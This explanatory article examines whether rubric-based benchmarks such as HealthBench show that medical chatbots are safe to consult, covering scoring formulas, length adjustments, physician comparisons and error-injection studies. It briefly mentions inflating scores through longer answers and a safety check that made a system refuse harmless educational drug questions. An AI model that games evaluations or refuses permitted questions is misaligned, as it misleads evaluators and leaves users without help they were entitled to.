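# Can rubric scores show that a medical chatbot is safe for consultations?

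## What it means to validate a medical chatbot

A medical chatbot is a computer program that answers health questions in everyday language. Current ones run on a large language model, a system that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write replies. Some companies build chatbots only for medicine, but many people ask a general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, about their health.

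Developers now grade these replies mostly with rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth positive or negative points, and a grader (a person or another language model) decides which criteria an answer meets. The rubric score is the points an answer earns as a share of the most it could earn, averaged over all the test conversations. Whether a high score shows that a chatbot is safe to consult depends on what evidence is needed to call it safe. Medical regulators use the word "validation" for providing that evidence.

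### Why free text has no answer key

An older kind of health chatbot follows a decision tree. It asks fixed questions, each with a fixed set of replies, so a tester can check every path. Chatbots that run on language models have no fixed paths to check. According to HLTH's trade news report *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026), such software accepts open-ended requests, performs many tasks and can give different responses to similar inputs. *Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation* (Hua, Xia and colleagues, 2025) adds that these chatbots are often built on a larger model, so both the output and the underlying model can change during testing.

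For some years developers avoided the problem by giving models medical exams. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, and a computer can mark thousands of them in seconds. But an exam question includes all the relevant facts and offers four or five options. Suppose instead that a woman writes that her 71-year-old father has been dizzy since he started a new blood pressure pill, and asks whether he should stop taking it. A good chatbot might ask which pill it is, tell her to have him sit down and to measure his blood pressure, explain which symptoms mean she should call for help at once, or send her to the doctor who prescribed the drug. Two good replies could therefore have hardly a sentence in common, and a bad reply could share most of its sentences with a good one but omit an important warning.

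Exam marks are also weak evidence of medical understanding. In *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft Research study from September 2025 that tested six leading models on altered versions of medical benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The models often picked the right answer even after the researchers removed the image the question was about, and trivial changes of wording made them switch answers. Those models are now old, but the flaw was partly in the tests. Psychologists would call it a failure of construct validity, because the test did not measure what its users thought it measured.

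Rubrics let developers grade the kind of answer that people actually receive. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company works with hundreds of physicians to write realistic health scenarios and, for each, a detailed account of what a strong response should do. The criteria include accuracy, safety, completeness and whether the answer directs people to more urgent care when they need it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), a study of the grading behind OpenAI's best-known health test, starts from the observation that evaluating such answers takes expert human judgement.

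Hua and colleagues found no widely accepted guideline for evaluating health chatbots, and observed that users often rely on companies' advertising instead. They identified 11 separate frameworks and condensed them into 271 questions, about a fifth of which concerned safety, privacy and fairness.

### How many people ask

OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week as of July 2026. In January, the company's figure was 230 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026). OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), also from January, reported that more than 40 million people asked such questions every day and that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about healthcare.

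These are a company's figures about its own product, but outside researchers have found health to be at least as prominent. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by a panel of 65,689 American adults. About one in ten was mainly about health and medicine, the largest of 28 subjects, and a broader count that includes emotional support brings the share to 22%. Nearly half of the participants had at least one conversation in which health was the main or a secondary subject. Health's share peaks at around five and six in the morning, when few doctors' offices are open. People who volunteer their conversations may differ from people who don't, so the exact percentages may not hold for all users.

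Surveys also cover people who use other chatbots. A survey that West Health ran with the polling company Gallup in late 2025 found that one in four US adults, or more than 66 million people, had used AI for health information or advice (West Health, 2026). In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Asked about eight possible health reasons for using a chatbot, 34% gave at least one, including 44% of adults under 30 and 17% of those 65 and over. A quarter of all adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

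### What the product is for, and what people do with it

The items on Pew's list differ a good deal in what hangs on the answer. Regulators deal with such differences through the idea of intended use, which is the maker's statement of what a product is for, who uses it and in what setting. In the United States the law looks past the statement itself. Under eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, the passage of the federal regulations that explains the term, what counts is the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. Their words can show that intent, and so can the product's design or the way they distribute it. (Intended use also bears on whether the law treats a product as a medical device at all.)

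General chatbots fit this idea badly. Tobey and colleagues quote a 2025 summit report in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which says that generative tools can do so many things that they seriously challenge the whole intended-use framework. When OpenAI opened a separate health space in ChatGPT in January 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described it as an experience for "health and wellness". But OpenAI found that, among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, and in July it made connected health information available across all conversations. OpenAI says that the product supports professional care and does not replace it. It also says that it is training its models to recognise when a person may need professional care, which is a judgement about urgency even if the product is described as being for wellness.

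A second term, consultation use, describes what people do with a chatbot, whatever its maker intends. It means use in which a person describes a health problem and the chatbot's reply may shape diagnosis, treatment or the decision to seek care. Asking what a spleen does is not consultation use. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) gives an example of consultation use, a woman who usually asks ChatGPT whether something is serious before she books a medical appointment.

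Her habit is common enough to show up in polls. Most people who ask AI about health do so alongside ordinary care, but Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider in the previous 30 days because of what the AI told them, a projected 14 million US adults. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found that 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health advice, the figure was 42%. The polls don't measure whether the people who stayed away needed care, but they do show that chatbots' answers already affect who goes to the clinic.

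### A lab result and a chest pain

Validation means showing with evidence that a product does what its intended use requires, for its real users in its real setting. This definition follows that of regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose 2006 glossary for companies that clean and resell single-use devices asked for objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements of "a specific intended use". A specific use is harder to name for a chatbot than for a resterilised instrument, because a chatbot has no single job. Showing that it does one task well may provide little evidence about another.

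Two products might run on the same language model. The first sits in a hospital's records system and explains a laboratory result to the doctor who ordered it. It tells the doctor that the patient's potassium is high and lists the usual causes, one of which is damage to the blood sample on its way to the lab. The doctor knows the patient, can open the chart or repeat the test, and has the training to notice if the explanation is wrong.

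The second is an app that a man with chest pain uses to find out whether to go to hospital. The app has only what he types, and he may not think to mention that the pain reaches his jaw or that his brother had a heart attack at 50. No doctor reads the answer before the man acts on it.

Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the condition needs, such as telling a user who is having a heart attack to book an appointment next week. Over-triage is advice to seek more urgent care than needed, such as telling a user with a pulled muscle to call an ambulance. Under-triage can kill the user. Over-triage gives him a frightening and perhaps expensive night, adds to the queue in the emergency department, and may make him slower to believe the next warning. An app would be useless if it avoided under-triage by sending everyone to hospital.

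To validate the lab tool, its maker would have to show that the explanations are right for the results this hospital produces, and that doctors who read them still catch the occasional wrong one. To validate the app, its maker would have to show that it recognises emergencies in the words frightened people use, asks for what they leave out, and gives advice they understand and follow. Validating the lab tool would not count as evidence for the app. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the agency's recent discussion paper similarly places what such software does on a range, from purely informational output, such as a health risk score, to acting without a human, such as prescribing a drug. The chest-pain app only gives information, but the man who reads it will act on it within minutes.

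### Accurate, useful and popular

Validating a medical chatbot means checking more than its accuracy. The app could describe heartburn, muscle strain and angina without error and still fail the man by not telling him to call an ambulance.

Surveys measure usefulness by asking users, who generally rate chatbots favorably. Kikuchi and colleagues found that among the people in the Pew survey who use chatbots for health, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and only 5% not too helpful or not at all helpful. But people usually ask because they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to check it. A man whose chest pain was a warning sign might well rate an app that told him to go back to sleep as very helpful if he felt better by morning. Users themselves seem to distinguish helpfulness from reliability, since only about a third of Gallup's recent users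 said they trust the health information that AI gives them.

People say they turn to chatbots partly for speed and low cost, but a fast, free chatbot can still be wrong. Hundreds of millions of weekly users show that people want such a service, but not how often it errs, because nobody systematically follows up what happened to the people who asked.

Regulators want clinical evidence. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), puts clinical evaluation in the same step as validation, before a product's release, and makes real-world performance a separate, later step. The FDA (2026) discussion paper likewise pairs benchmark tests with "clinical confirmation", its term for testing the finished product under real or realistic clinical conditions. Experience with AI-enabled medical devices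 gives some support for this approach. Tobey and colleagues cite a study of roughly 1,000 FDA-cleared devices, most of them nothing like chatbots. Among the devices that publicly traded companies later recalled, most had never been clinically tested, and many of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

### From a high score to a safe consultation

In its announcement, OpenAI presents rubric results as a measure of progress and does not claim that they prove its product safe. It reports that physicians also tested the health features before release, and it warns that ChatGPT can still make mistakes. But it also reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat its predecessor on HealthBench Professional, a rubric-based test of challenging health tasks, and a reader could easily conclude from this that the new models are safe to consult.

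That inference goes from a test result (the chatbot earned a high rubric score) to a claim about patients (it is safe for consultations). "Safe" here means that acting on the chatbot's answers rarely leads to severe harm, such as death or lasting injury. The inference requires five premises. If one of them is false, a score can still be informative, but it cannot support the conclusion alone.

1. **The criteria catch dangerous errors.** If an answer gives a wrong dose or misses an emergency, some criterion in the rubric covers the mistake and the answer loses points for it.

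2. **Graders agree on whether an answer meets the criteria.** Two competent graders, physicians or language models, would mark the same answer in the same way, so the score depends on the answer and hardly at all on who marked it.

3. **A high average means that severe harm is rare.** A chatbot that does well across all the test conversations taken together seldom produces the single answer that could kill or permanently injure someone.

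4. **Test conversations resemble real ones.** The people in the test, their complaints, the way they write and the details they forget are close enough to what the chatbot meets in use for results to carry over.

5. **Good answers lead to good decisions when people use them.** The man with chest pain tells the chatbot what it needs to know, understands the reply, and goes to hospital when it tells him to.

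## How a rubric score is calculated

The argument that a medical chatbot is safe to consult because it scores well starts from a single number that developers calculate. The best-known source of such numbers is HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI released in May 2025.

### Conversations, criteria and points

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and either a member of the public or a health professional, as The National Law Review's *HealthBench* explains. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI generated some with language models, took others from people trying to provoke bad answers, and selected for difficulty. The conversations are not transcripts of real consultations. Each one ends with a message from the user, and the chatbot under test writes only the next reply. If that reply asks the user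 a question, nobody answers, and the grader can only give credit for asking it.

The 262 physicians who worked on the test had practised in 60 countries. They wrote 48,562 different criteria, about ten for each conversation, because a good answer about a child's fever has little in common with a good answer about a knee replacement. A criterion is a statement that is either true or false of a reply, such as "it tells the user to stop taking ibuprofen", and is worth between −10 and +10 points.

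The grader, which for OpenAI was its own model GPT-4.1, according to TechRound, then checks the response against each criterion on the list. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the test by sending the grader each criterion in a separate request, which keeps one decision from influencing the next. No criterion earns partial credit. One full run of HealthBench takes about 50,000 grading decisions, far more than a panel of physicians could make every time a developer changes a model. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This result is more reassuring if physicians agree with one another often.

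The arithmetic takes two steps:

*Score for one conversation* = points earned ÷ total of the positive points on offer

*Overall score* = average of the conversation scores, with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any above 1 lowered to 1

Developers usually multiply the result by 100. Penalties reduce the points earned but are not included in the total in the denominator, so a reply that loses more points than it earns gets a negative score for that conversation. Because the formula divides each conversation's points by its own total, a conversation about dry skin counts as much in the average as one about a stroke.

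### Grading the man with chest pain

In an invented example, the man with chest pain from the previous section writes that he is 54, his chest has felt tight for forty minutes, he is sweating, and he had a curry last night. He asks what he can take for it. Suppose physicians have written five criteria for this message, and the positive points add up to 26.

One chatbot explains in plain words that chest tightness with sweating can come from the heart even when it feels like indigestion. It asks the man whether the pain spreads to his arm or jaw and whether heart disease runs in his family, and recommends that he see his doctor this week. Another chatbot replies only, "Call an ambulance now, and don't drive yourself."

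| Criterion | Points | Thorough answer | One-line answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | not met | met |
| Explains that these symptoms can mean a heart attack | +7 | met | not met |
| Asks about pain in the arm or jaw and about family history | +5 | met | not met |
| Uses plain words | +4 | met | met |
| Suggests an indigestion remedy and waiting to see if it helps | −8 | not met | not met |
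| **Points earned, out of 26** | | 16 | 14 |
| **Score** | | 62% | 54% |

The thorough answer gets the higher score, even though it under-triages the patient and could kill him. Its 62% would also be a respectable score on the real HealthBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model in September, gives HealthBench scores for five recent models, whose averages before any adjustment ranged from 55.4 to 58.7.

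Making the ambulance criterion worth more would lower the thorough answer's score, but that criterion already carries the maximum of 10 points. Because the other criteria total 16 points, it would have to be worth more than 16 to bring the score below 50%. Adding detail to the rubric can raise the score further. If the physicians added four sensible criteria worth 5 points each, and the thorough answer met them all, it would earn 36 points out of 46, or 78%.

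A penalty works better. If the physicians add a criterion that subtracts 10 points for recommending a routine appointment, the thorough answer's score drops to 6 out of 26, or 23%. HealthBench allows such criteria, but someone has to foresee each mistake, and Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics often miss errors that nobody foresaw.

Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba changed the formula instead. Their Chinese-language test, *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. They object that an average rewards replies for scattered points even when they omit a key safety check, so they give no credit until a reply meets 10 of the 30 criteria. The tenth criterion earns 1/21 of full marks, and each further one adds another 1/21. The 11 models they tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of criteria, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% under this rule.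 The rule might still have given credit to the thorough answer, because all the criteria have equal weight and a reply can meet ten of them without mentioning an ambulance. Zheng and colleagues leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

### Hard and Consensus

OpenAI also reports scores on two subsets of HealthBench. HealthBench Hard contains especially difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria that at least two physicians validated. A model's score varies widely with the subset used. In OpenAI's chart of its 2025 models, GPT-5 in its slower "thinking" mode scored 67.2 on the full test, 46.2 on Hard and 95.7 on Consensus. The older GPT-4o scored 32.0 on the full test, 0.0 on Hard and 88.7 on Consensus. The 0.0 may well be a negative average that the formula raised to zero.

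A model can therefore score zero on the hard conversations and nearly 89 on the criteria that physicians most clearly endorse, so someone who reads that a chatbot "scored 95 on HealthBench" needs to know which version was used. Consensus also no longer separates good models from better ones, since GPT-6 Astra scored 95.5 in September 2026, about the same as GPT-5 a year earlier.

The full test has a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI now believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling for the strongest models, a level above which differences between scores reveal little about the answers. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project outside OpenAI that compares medical AI systems, ran eight models on HealthBench and left it out of its index because the scores barely distinguished them. OpenAI and InclusionMed now use HealthBench's successor.

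### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 to test how well chatbots help clinicians. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), who built a medical AI system and ran it on the test, report in *MDIA* that OpenAI reduced 15,079 conversations from physicians to 525. The tasks include questions about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. As on the older test, the chatbot writes the next reply, which is scored against a rubric that physicians wrote for that case. The formula is also the same.

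OpenAI made the set difficult on purpose. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from red teaming, in which physicians deliberately looked for weaknesses in the models, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A score on this test is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot performs in a doctor's routine work. The test also assumes that the user is a doctor, so the man with chest pain could appear in it only through a doctor's description, and the doctor would read the reply before he did.

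Scores also depend on the program that runs the test and on the grader. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician sends more than one message, for instance a question about the FODMAP diet (a diet for irritable bowels) and then a request for a table of the permitted foods. Cruz and Rey-Blanco noticed that a standard program for running the test passes on only the last message, so the chatbot receives the request for a table without the earlier question about the diet. When they passed on the whole conversation, their system's score rose from 61.0 to 66.0 with no change to the system itself. A later version of the system scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

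In another experiment, Cruz and Rey-Blanco changed when the system checked for dangerous combinations of drug and patient, such as isotretinoin in pregnancy. The check had run only when the task was to produce something like a prescription or a discharge leaflet. When they extended it to every task in a trial of 50 cases, the score fell by 13.8 points because the system began refusing harmless educational questions that mentioned a drug. Those refusals deserved to lose points, since they helped nobody. But the score combines caution and helpfulness, so a reader cannot tell from the total alone whether a model gained points by becoming safer or by becoming more forthcoming.

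### The price of a long answer

A longer reply has more chances to meet a positive criterion. OpenAI acknowledges that developers could use this to raise scores without making answers any safer or more useful, so it now corrects for length. A reply of 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, keeps its score. Longer replies lose points and shorter ones gain them, at a fixed rate for every 500 characters:

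*Adjusted score* = raw score − rate × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

The penalty for each 500 characters over the limit is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. GPT-6 Astra's replies on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,185 characters, which is 2.37 blocks of 500 over the limit. At 1.47 points a block, the penalty is 3.5 points, which reduces its raw score of 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI does not mention the penalty in the models' instructions.

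At the HealthBench rate, the correction adds nearly 12 points to the one-line answer to the man with chest pain, which is about 50 characters long, and raises its score to 66%. The thorough answer would stay at 62% if it ran to 2,000 characters. The short answer benefits by luck, because an equally short reply telling him to take an antacid would gain the same number of points.

### Scores in September 2026

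The GPT-6 Astra system card gives both kinds of score. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor.

| Test | Sol, raw | Astra, raw | Sol, length-adjusted | Astra, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 64.1 | 68.2 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 55.6 | 56.9 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.1 | 34.2 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.3 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

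Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the card, had the highest score of the five models on HealthBench Professional, both with and without the adjustment for length. On the original HealthBench, it leads only after the adjustment. Its raw score was 56.9, compared with 58.4 for the older GPT-5.5 and 58.7 for GPT-5.6 Terra, a sibling of Sol. Both of those models wrote longer replies, averaging about 2,300 characters to Astra's 1,760.

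Comparisons across years are riskier still. GPT-5's 2025 score of 67.2 is about ten points above Astra's raw score on nominally the same test, and OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become that much worse at answering health questions. Length could explain the gap if GPT-5's replies were about twice as long as Astra's, because ten points correspond to about 1,700 characters at OpenAI's rate. A change in the grader or in how OpenAI ran the test could also have contributed. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores less than three weeks after release because it had run the evaluation with a wrong setting.

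InclusionMed used a more careful procedure. It put each of its 525 cases to each model eight times, adjusted for the length of every reply, and averaged each model's 4,200 grades. It also broke the results down by type of task. The ten models ranked highest in its overall index all did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions, a difference that a single score hides.

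### What "outscored physicians" means

OpenAI's models first beat physicians on one of its rubrics in 2025, when o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher on HealthBench than answers that physicians had written. The claim attracted more attention with HealthBench Professional. The Decoder gives the first results. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for health professionals with its own search of the medical literature. GPT-5.4 by itself scored 48.1, and the physician-written answers scored 43.7. (InclusionMed describes the length adjustment as part of the test's own scoring procedure, so these are probably adjusted figures.)

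Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and xAI's Grok 4.20 36.1. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate a statistical uncertainty of about 2.3 points in their own system's score on 525 cases. If the uncertainty was similar here, Gemini and the physicians were statistically tied, and the lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians was far too large to be chance.

The physicians had as much time as they wanted and could use the internet. "Outscored physicians" means that on 525 written tasks, with difficult ones over-represented, the model's replies earned a larger share of the rubric points on average than the physicians' replies. That is a real achievement, and the choice of tasks did not obviously favour the model, since physicians had looked for conversations that exposed the models' weaknesses and nobody had selected conversations that doctors would handle badly.

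Physicians can score below 50% on a rubric without being wrong more than half the time. For ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues asked physicians at leading Chinese hospitals to answer 285 of its cases, and had other physicians grade the answers. On average the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. These doctors probably answered the question and stopped, as experts do, rather than getting two-thirds of their medicine wrong. The rubric also gave points for explanations and precautions that they may have thought unnecessary or not bothered to type. The same may be true of the physicians in OpenAI's test. Its length adjustment could make up for only a little of this, since at 1.47 points per 500 characters even an empty reply gains less than 6 points, and ChatGPT for Clinicians led by more than 15.

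A score of 59 means that the chatbot's replies to hard questions contained 59% of what physicians would have liked to see, not that 41% of the replies were bad. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, physicians tried the same product on 6,924 conversations in their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Neither figure can be converted into the other, because the second is the share of replies in which physicians found nothing seriously wrong. A reader who cares about safety would want to know about the remaining 0.4%, or roughly 28 conversations.

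The physician comparison also leaves out most of what a doctor does. In a clinic, the doctor can ask the man where it hurts, notice that he is grey and order an ECG. On the test, the doctor types one reply to a fixed text, which is normal for a chatbot but unusual for a physician. OpenAI also wrote the test, ran it and sells the top-scoring chatbot, though it has published the data so that others can repeat the test. According to The Decoder, it is unclear how much of the 11-point gap between ChatGPT for Clinicians and plain GPT-5.4 comes from the clinical setup and how much from OpenAI's test design.

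OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports a comparison that avoids some of the problems with rubrics. Physicians again wrote replies to health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models, across 3,500 reviewed responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, then the model available to free users, above the physicians on every quality it considered, and found that the model less often missed red flags or failed to refer someone to care. The frequency of these failures is closer to what the man with chest pain needs to know than any average of rubric points, because such a failure could kill him. However, OpenAI was studying its own model, and the panel judged the replies without seeing what patients would do after reading them.

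## Whether rubrics catch dangerous errors

The first premise is that a rubric's criteria catch dangerous errors. Suppose a chatbot tells the man with chest pain to call an ambulance and chew 300 mg of aspirin while he waits, which is common first-aid advice. If it said 3,000 mg instead, it would be telling a man who may be having a heart attack to take ten times the usual dose. Both answers would get the same score, because none of the five criteria in the previous section mentions aspirin.

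A more careful physician might have written a criterion about the dose. Farrow and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured how often real rubrics miss such errors.

### One error at a time

They used error injection, which means they put one known error into an otherwise unchanged answer, graded both versions, and checked whether the score changed. The error is the only difference between the two versions, whereas answers from two different chatbots differ in hundreds of ways, and nobody can tell which difference changed the score.

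The team compiled 13 types of error from published studies of medical chatbots' mistakes and revised the list with clinicians. Four are errors of fact: a wrong dose, a wrong threshold (the value at which to act, such as the potassium level that calls for emergency care), a treatment that contradicts the evidence, and an invented study or statistic. Three concern the patient's case: a wrong diagnosis, an extra diagnosis that nothing supports, and a missed contraindication (recommending a treatment that is unsafe for this patient). Two are under-triage and over-triage. Two are omissions: leaving out an essential step or warning, and failing to ask for necessary information. The last two are overconfidence and overgeneralisation (applying a finding about one group of patients to everyone).

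OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two other models independently identified which errors could fit each answer, since a dosage error needs an answer that mentions a drug, and the team went ahead only where both agreed. A further model then planted the error. It had no access to the rubric, which matters because an error designed to break a particular criterion would be much more likely to lower the score. Software checked that the edit was small. For a dosage error, the model could delete at most six tokens (the short pieces of text that language models work with) and add at most six. Another model checked that the error was present, that it could plausibly affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and that the answer still read smoothly.

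This produced 1,921 pairs of answers from a sample of 500 HealthBench conversations, 1,723 pairs from HealthBench Professional, and 2,700 from LiveMedBench, a test built from real medical cases found online. The team graded each pair with the rubric and usual grader of the test it came from.

Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then judged whether the change in each of 117 HealthBench pairs could alter the patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers assessed each pair, and in 80.3% of the 234 reviews they said it could. In one answer about a child with an ear infection, the planted error replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen with aspirin as the suggested painkiller. Both reviewers caught it, and one cited the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious reaction that aspirin can trigger in children.

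The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs. They disagreed most about invented evidence, overconfidence, extra diagnoses and over-triage. In an answer about hair transplants, the planted error was a fictional registry study cited to support a figure that was already correct. A doctor thought the citation might persuade a patient to have the operation, while a physiotherapist thought it would change nothing. On the other nine types, reviewers agreed 84% of the time. For dosage errors, threshold errors and under-triage, reviewers said in all 18 reviews of each type that the error could change the patient's care, so if a rubric misses these errors, it is not because they were trivial.

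### How often the score changed

Each pair has three possible outcomes. The original can score higher than the altered answer, the two can tie, or the altered answer can score higher. Farrow and colleagues combine these into one number, the paired AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a measure common in research on diagnostic tests):

*Paired AUROC* = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + half the share of ties

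For example, if the original answer scores higher in three of ten pairs, the altered answer scores higher in one and the other six are ties, the paired AUROC is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, because each tie counts as half. A rubric that always scored the original higher would get 1. A rubric that tied every pair would get 0.5, about the same as tossing a coin.

The ten-pair example is close to the real result for HealthBench:

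| Test | Original higher | Tie | Altered answer higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

A tie was the most common outcome on all three tests. On HealthBench Professional, nearly nine in ten planted errors left the score unchanged. Farrow and colleagues think this is partly because its rubrics are short. The rubrics average about two criteria per conversation, compared with about eleven in the HealthBench sample, so an error has fewer chances to lower the score.

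The answer with the added medical error scored higher than the original in 11.2% of pairs. Much of this is probably noise in the grading. When the team regraded the same HealthBench answers on another day, with the same grader and settings, 13% of the pairs had a different outcome. Such noise should favor the original about as often as the altered answer. If all of the 11.2% is noise, then about as many of the cases in which the original scored higher are noise too, and the rubrics actually detected only about one planted error in five.

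Better graders helped somewhat, but even with the most successful one, most of the planted errors did not lower the answer's score. On a second set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, the original answer scored higher than the altered one in 30.8% of pairs when GPT-4.1 was the grader, 39.8% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 40.9% with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. GLM also scored the altered answer higher most often, in 17.2% of pairs.

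### Urgency and arithmetic

The averages combine types of error with very different results. For each type, the table shows the HealthBench results, the share of clinical reviews in which the reviewer said the error could change the patient's care, and the share of cases in which no criterion written for that conversation related to the error.

| Planted error | Could change care | No relevant criterion | Paired AUROC |
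|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 24% | 0.846 |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 45% | 0.774 |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 47% | 0.761 |
| Over-triage | 72% | 47% | 0.675 |
| Omitted step or warning | 94% | 35% | 0.615 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 0.593 |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 64% | 0.552 |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 72% | 0.541 |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 79% | 0.541 |
| Extra diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 0.524 |
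| Wrong threshold | 100% | 88% | 0.518 |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 95% | 0.516 |
| Failure to ask (only six pairs) | 56% | 33% | 0.335 |

HealthBench is best at detecting under-triage, the error that would kill the man with chest pain. The original answer scored higher than the version with this error in 73% of pairs. This makes sense, because a physician who reads the man's message can see that urgency matters and will write a criterion about it. Still, more than a quarter of the answers that wrongly told people to wait lost no points. On HealthBench Professional, the paired AUROC for under-triage was 0.531, which is indistinguishable from chance with 49 pairs.

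Rubrics are much worse at catching wrong numbers. In every clinical review of a dosage or threshold error, the reviewer judged that the error could change the patient's care, yet about 70% of these errors left the HealthBench score unchanged. In the comparison of three graders, the paired AUROC for threshold errors stayed between 0.537 and 0.549. Using a more capable grader made almost no difference, probably because the rubrics contained nothing to check the number against.

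### Why physicians can't list every error

Farrow and colleagues had three language models check whether each planted error was covered by any criterion that a physician had written for that conversation. No criterion was relevant to 66% of the errors overall, 24% of the under-triage errors and 88% of the threshold errors. A physician can foresee that an answer about chest pain might understate the urgency, but not that it will mention aspirin, a statin and a blood pressure target and get the target wrong. A rubric that covered every number an answer might contain would be longer than a textbook chapter, and most of it would be irrelevant to any given answer.

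Even a rubric with a relevant criterion might miss the error. The models counted a criterion as relevant to a dosage error if it mentioned the drug, but such a criterion may not state the right dose. For example, a response that recommends 3,000 mg of aspirin instead of 300 mg would still meet the criterion "Recommends aspirin while waiting for the ambulance."

A rubric can instead use broad criteria, such as "the answer contains no factual errors". HealthBench has 34 general criteria that appear in many conversations. They cover more kinds of error than specific criteria do, but the grader must supply the medical knowledge. They also separated original from altered answers less well than the specific criteria did (a paired AUROC of 0.54 against 0.61).

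The team studied this trade-off between coverage and specificity in a separate experiment with MedHallu, a set of medical questions, each with one correct and one false answer. They had two models, the small Qwen3-14B and GPT-4.1, grade 490 answer pairs, first with 12 general criteria and then with about 29 detailed ones per question. With the general criteria, Qwen3-14B reached a paired AUROC of 0.583 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.794. With the detailed ones, they reached 0.785 and 0.826, so spelling out the facts nearly made up for the small model's lack of knowledge. On the hardest questions, the small model with general criteria scored the false answer above the correct one more often than not.

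The criteria that checked specific facts accounted for most of the rubrics' ability to distinguish between answers. When the team removed those criteria and graded the hard questions again with GPT-4.1, ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. But this was a favourable case for rubrics, because the program that wrote the detailed criteria had access to the research abstract the correct answer came from. Physicians writing criteria for an open-ended conversation have no comparable source.

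Adding more criteria doesn't solve the problem. Longer HealthBench rubrics produced fewer ties, but the extra criteria broke ties in favour of the altered answer about as often as in favour of the original. Looking up the medical evidence first helps more, though not enough. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, built a system that searches trusted medical websites and writes criteria from what it finds. They tested it on 254 HealthBench conversations by planting one error in a good answer, for instance by deleting a warning sign or making the advice less urgent. The original and altered answers still tied in 61.8% of pairs, compared with 70.4% under a general rubric and 78.7% with no rubric.

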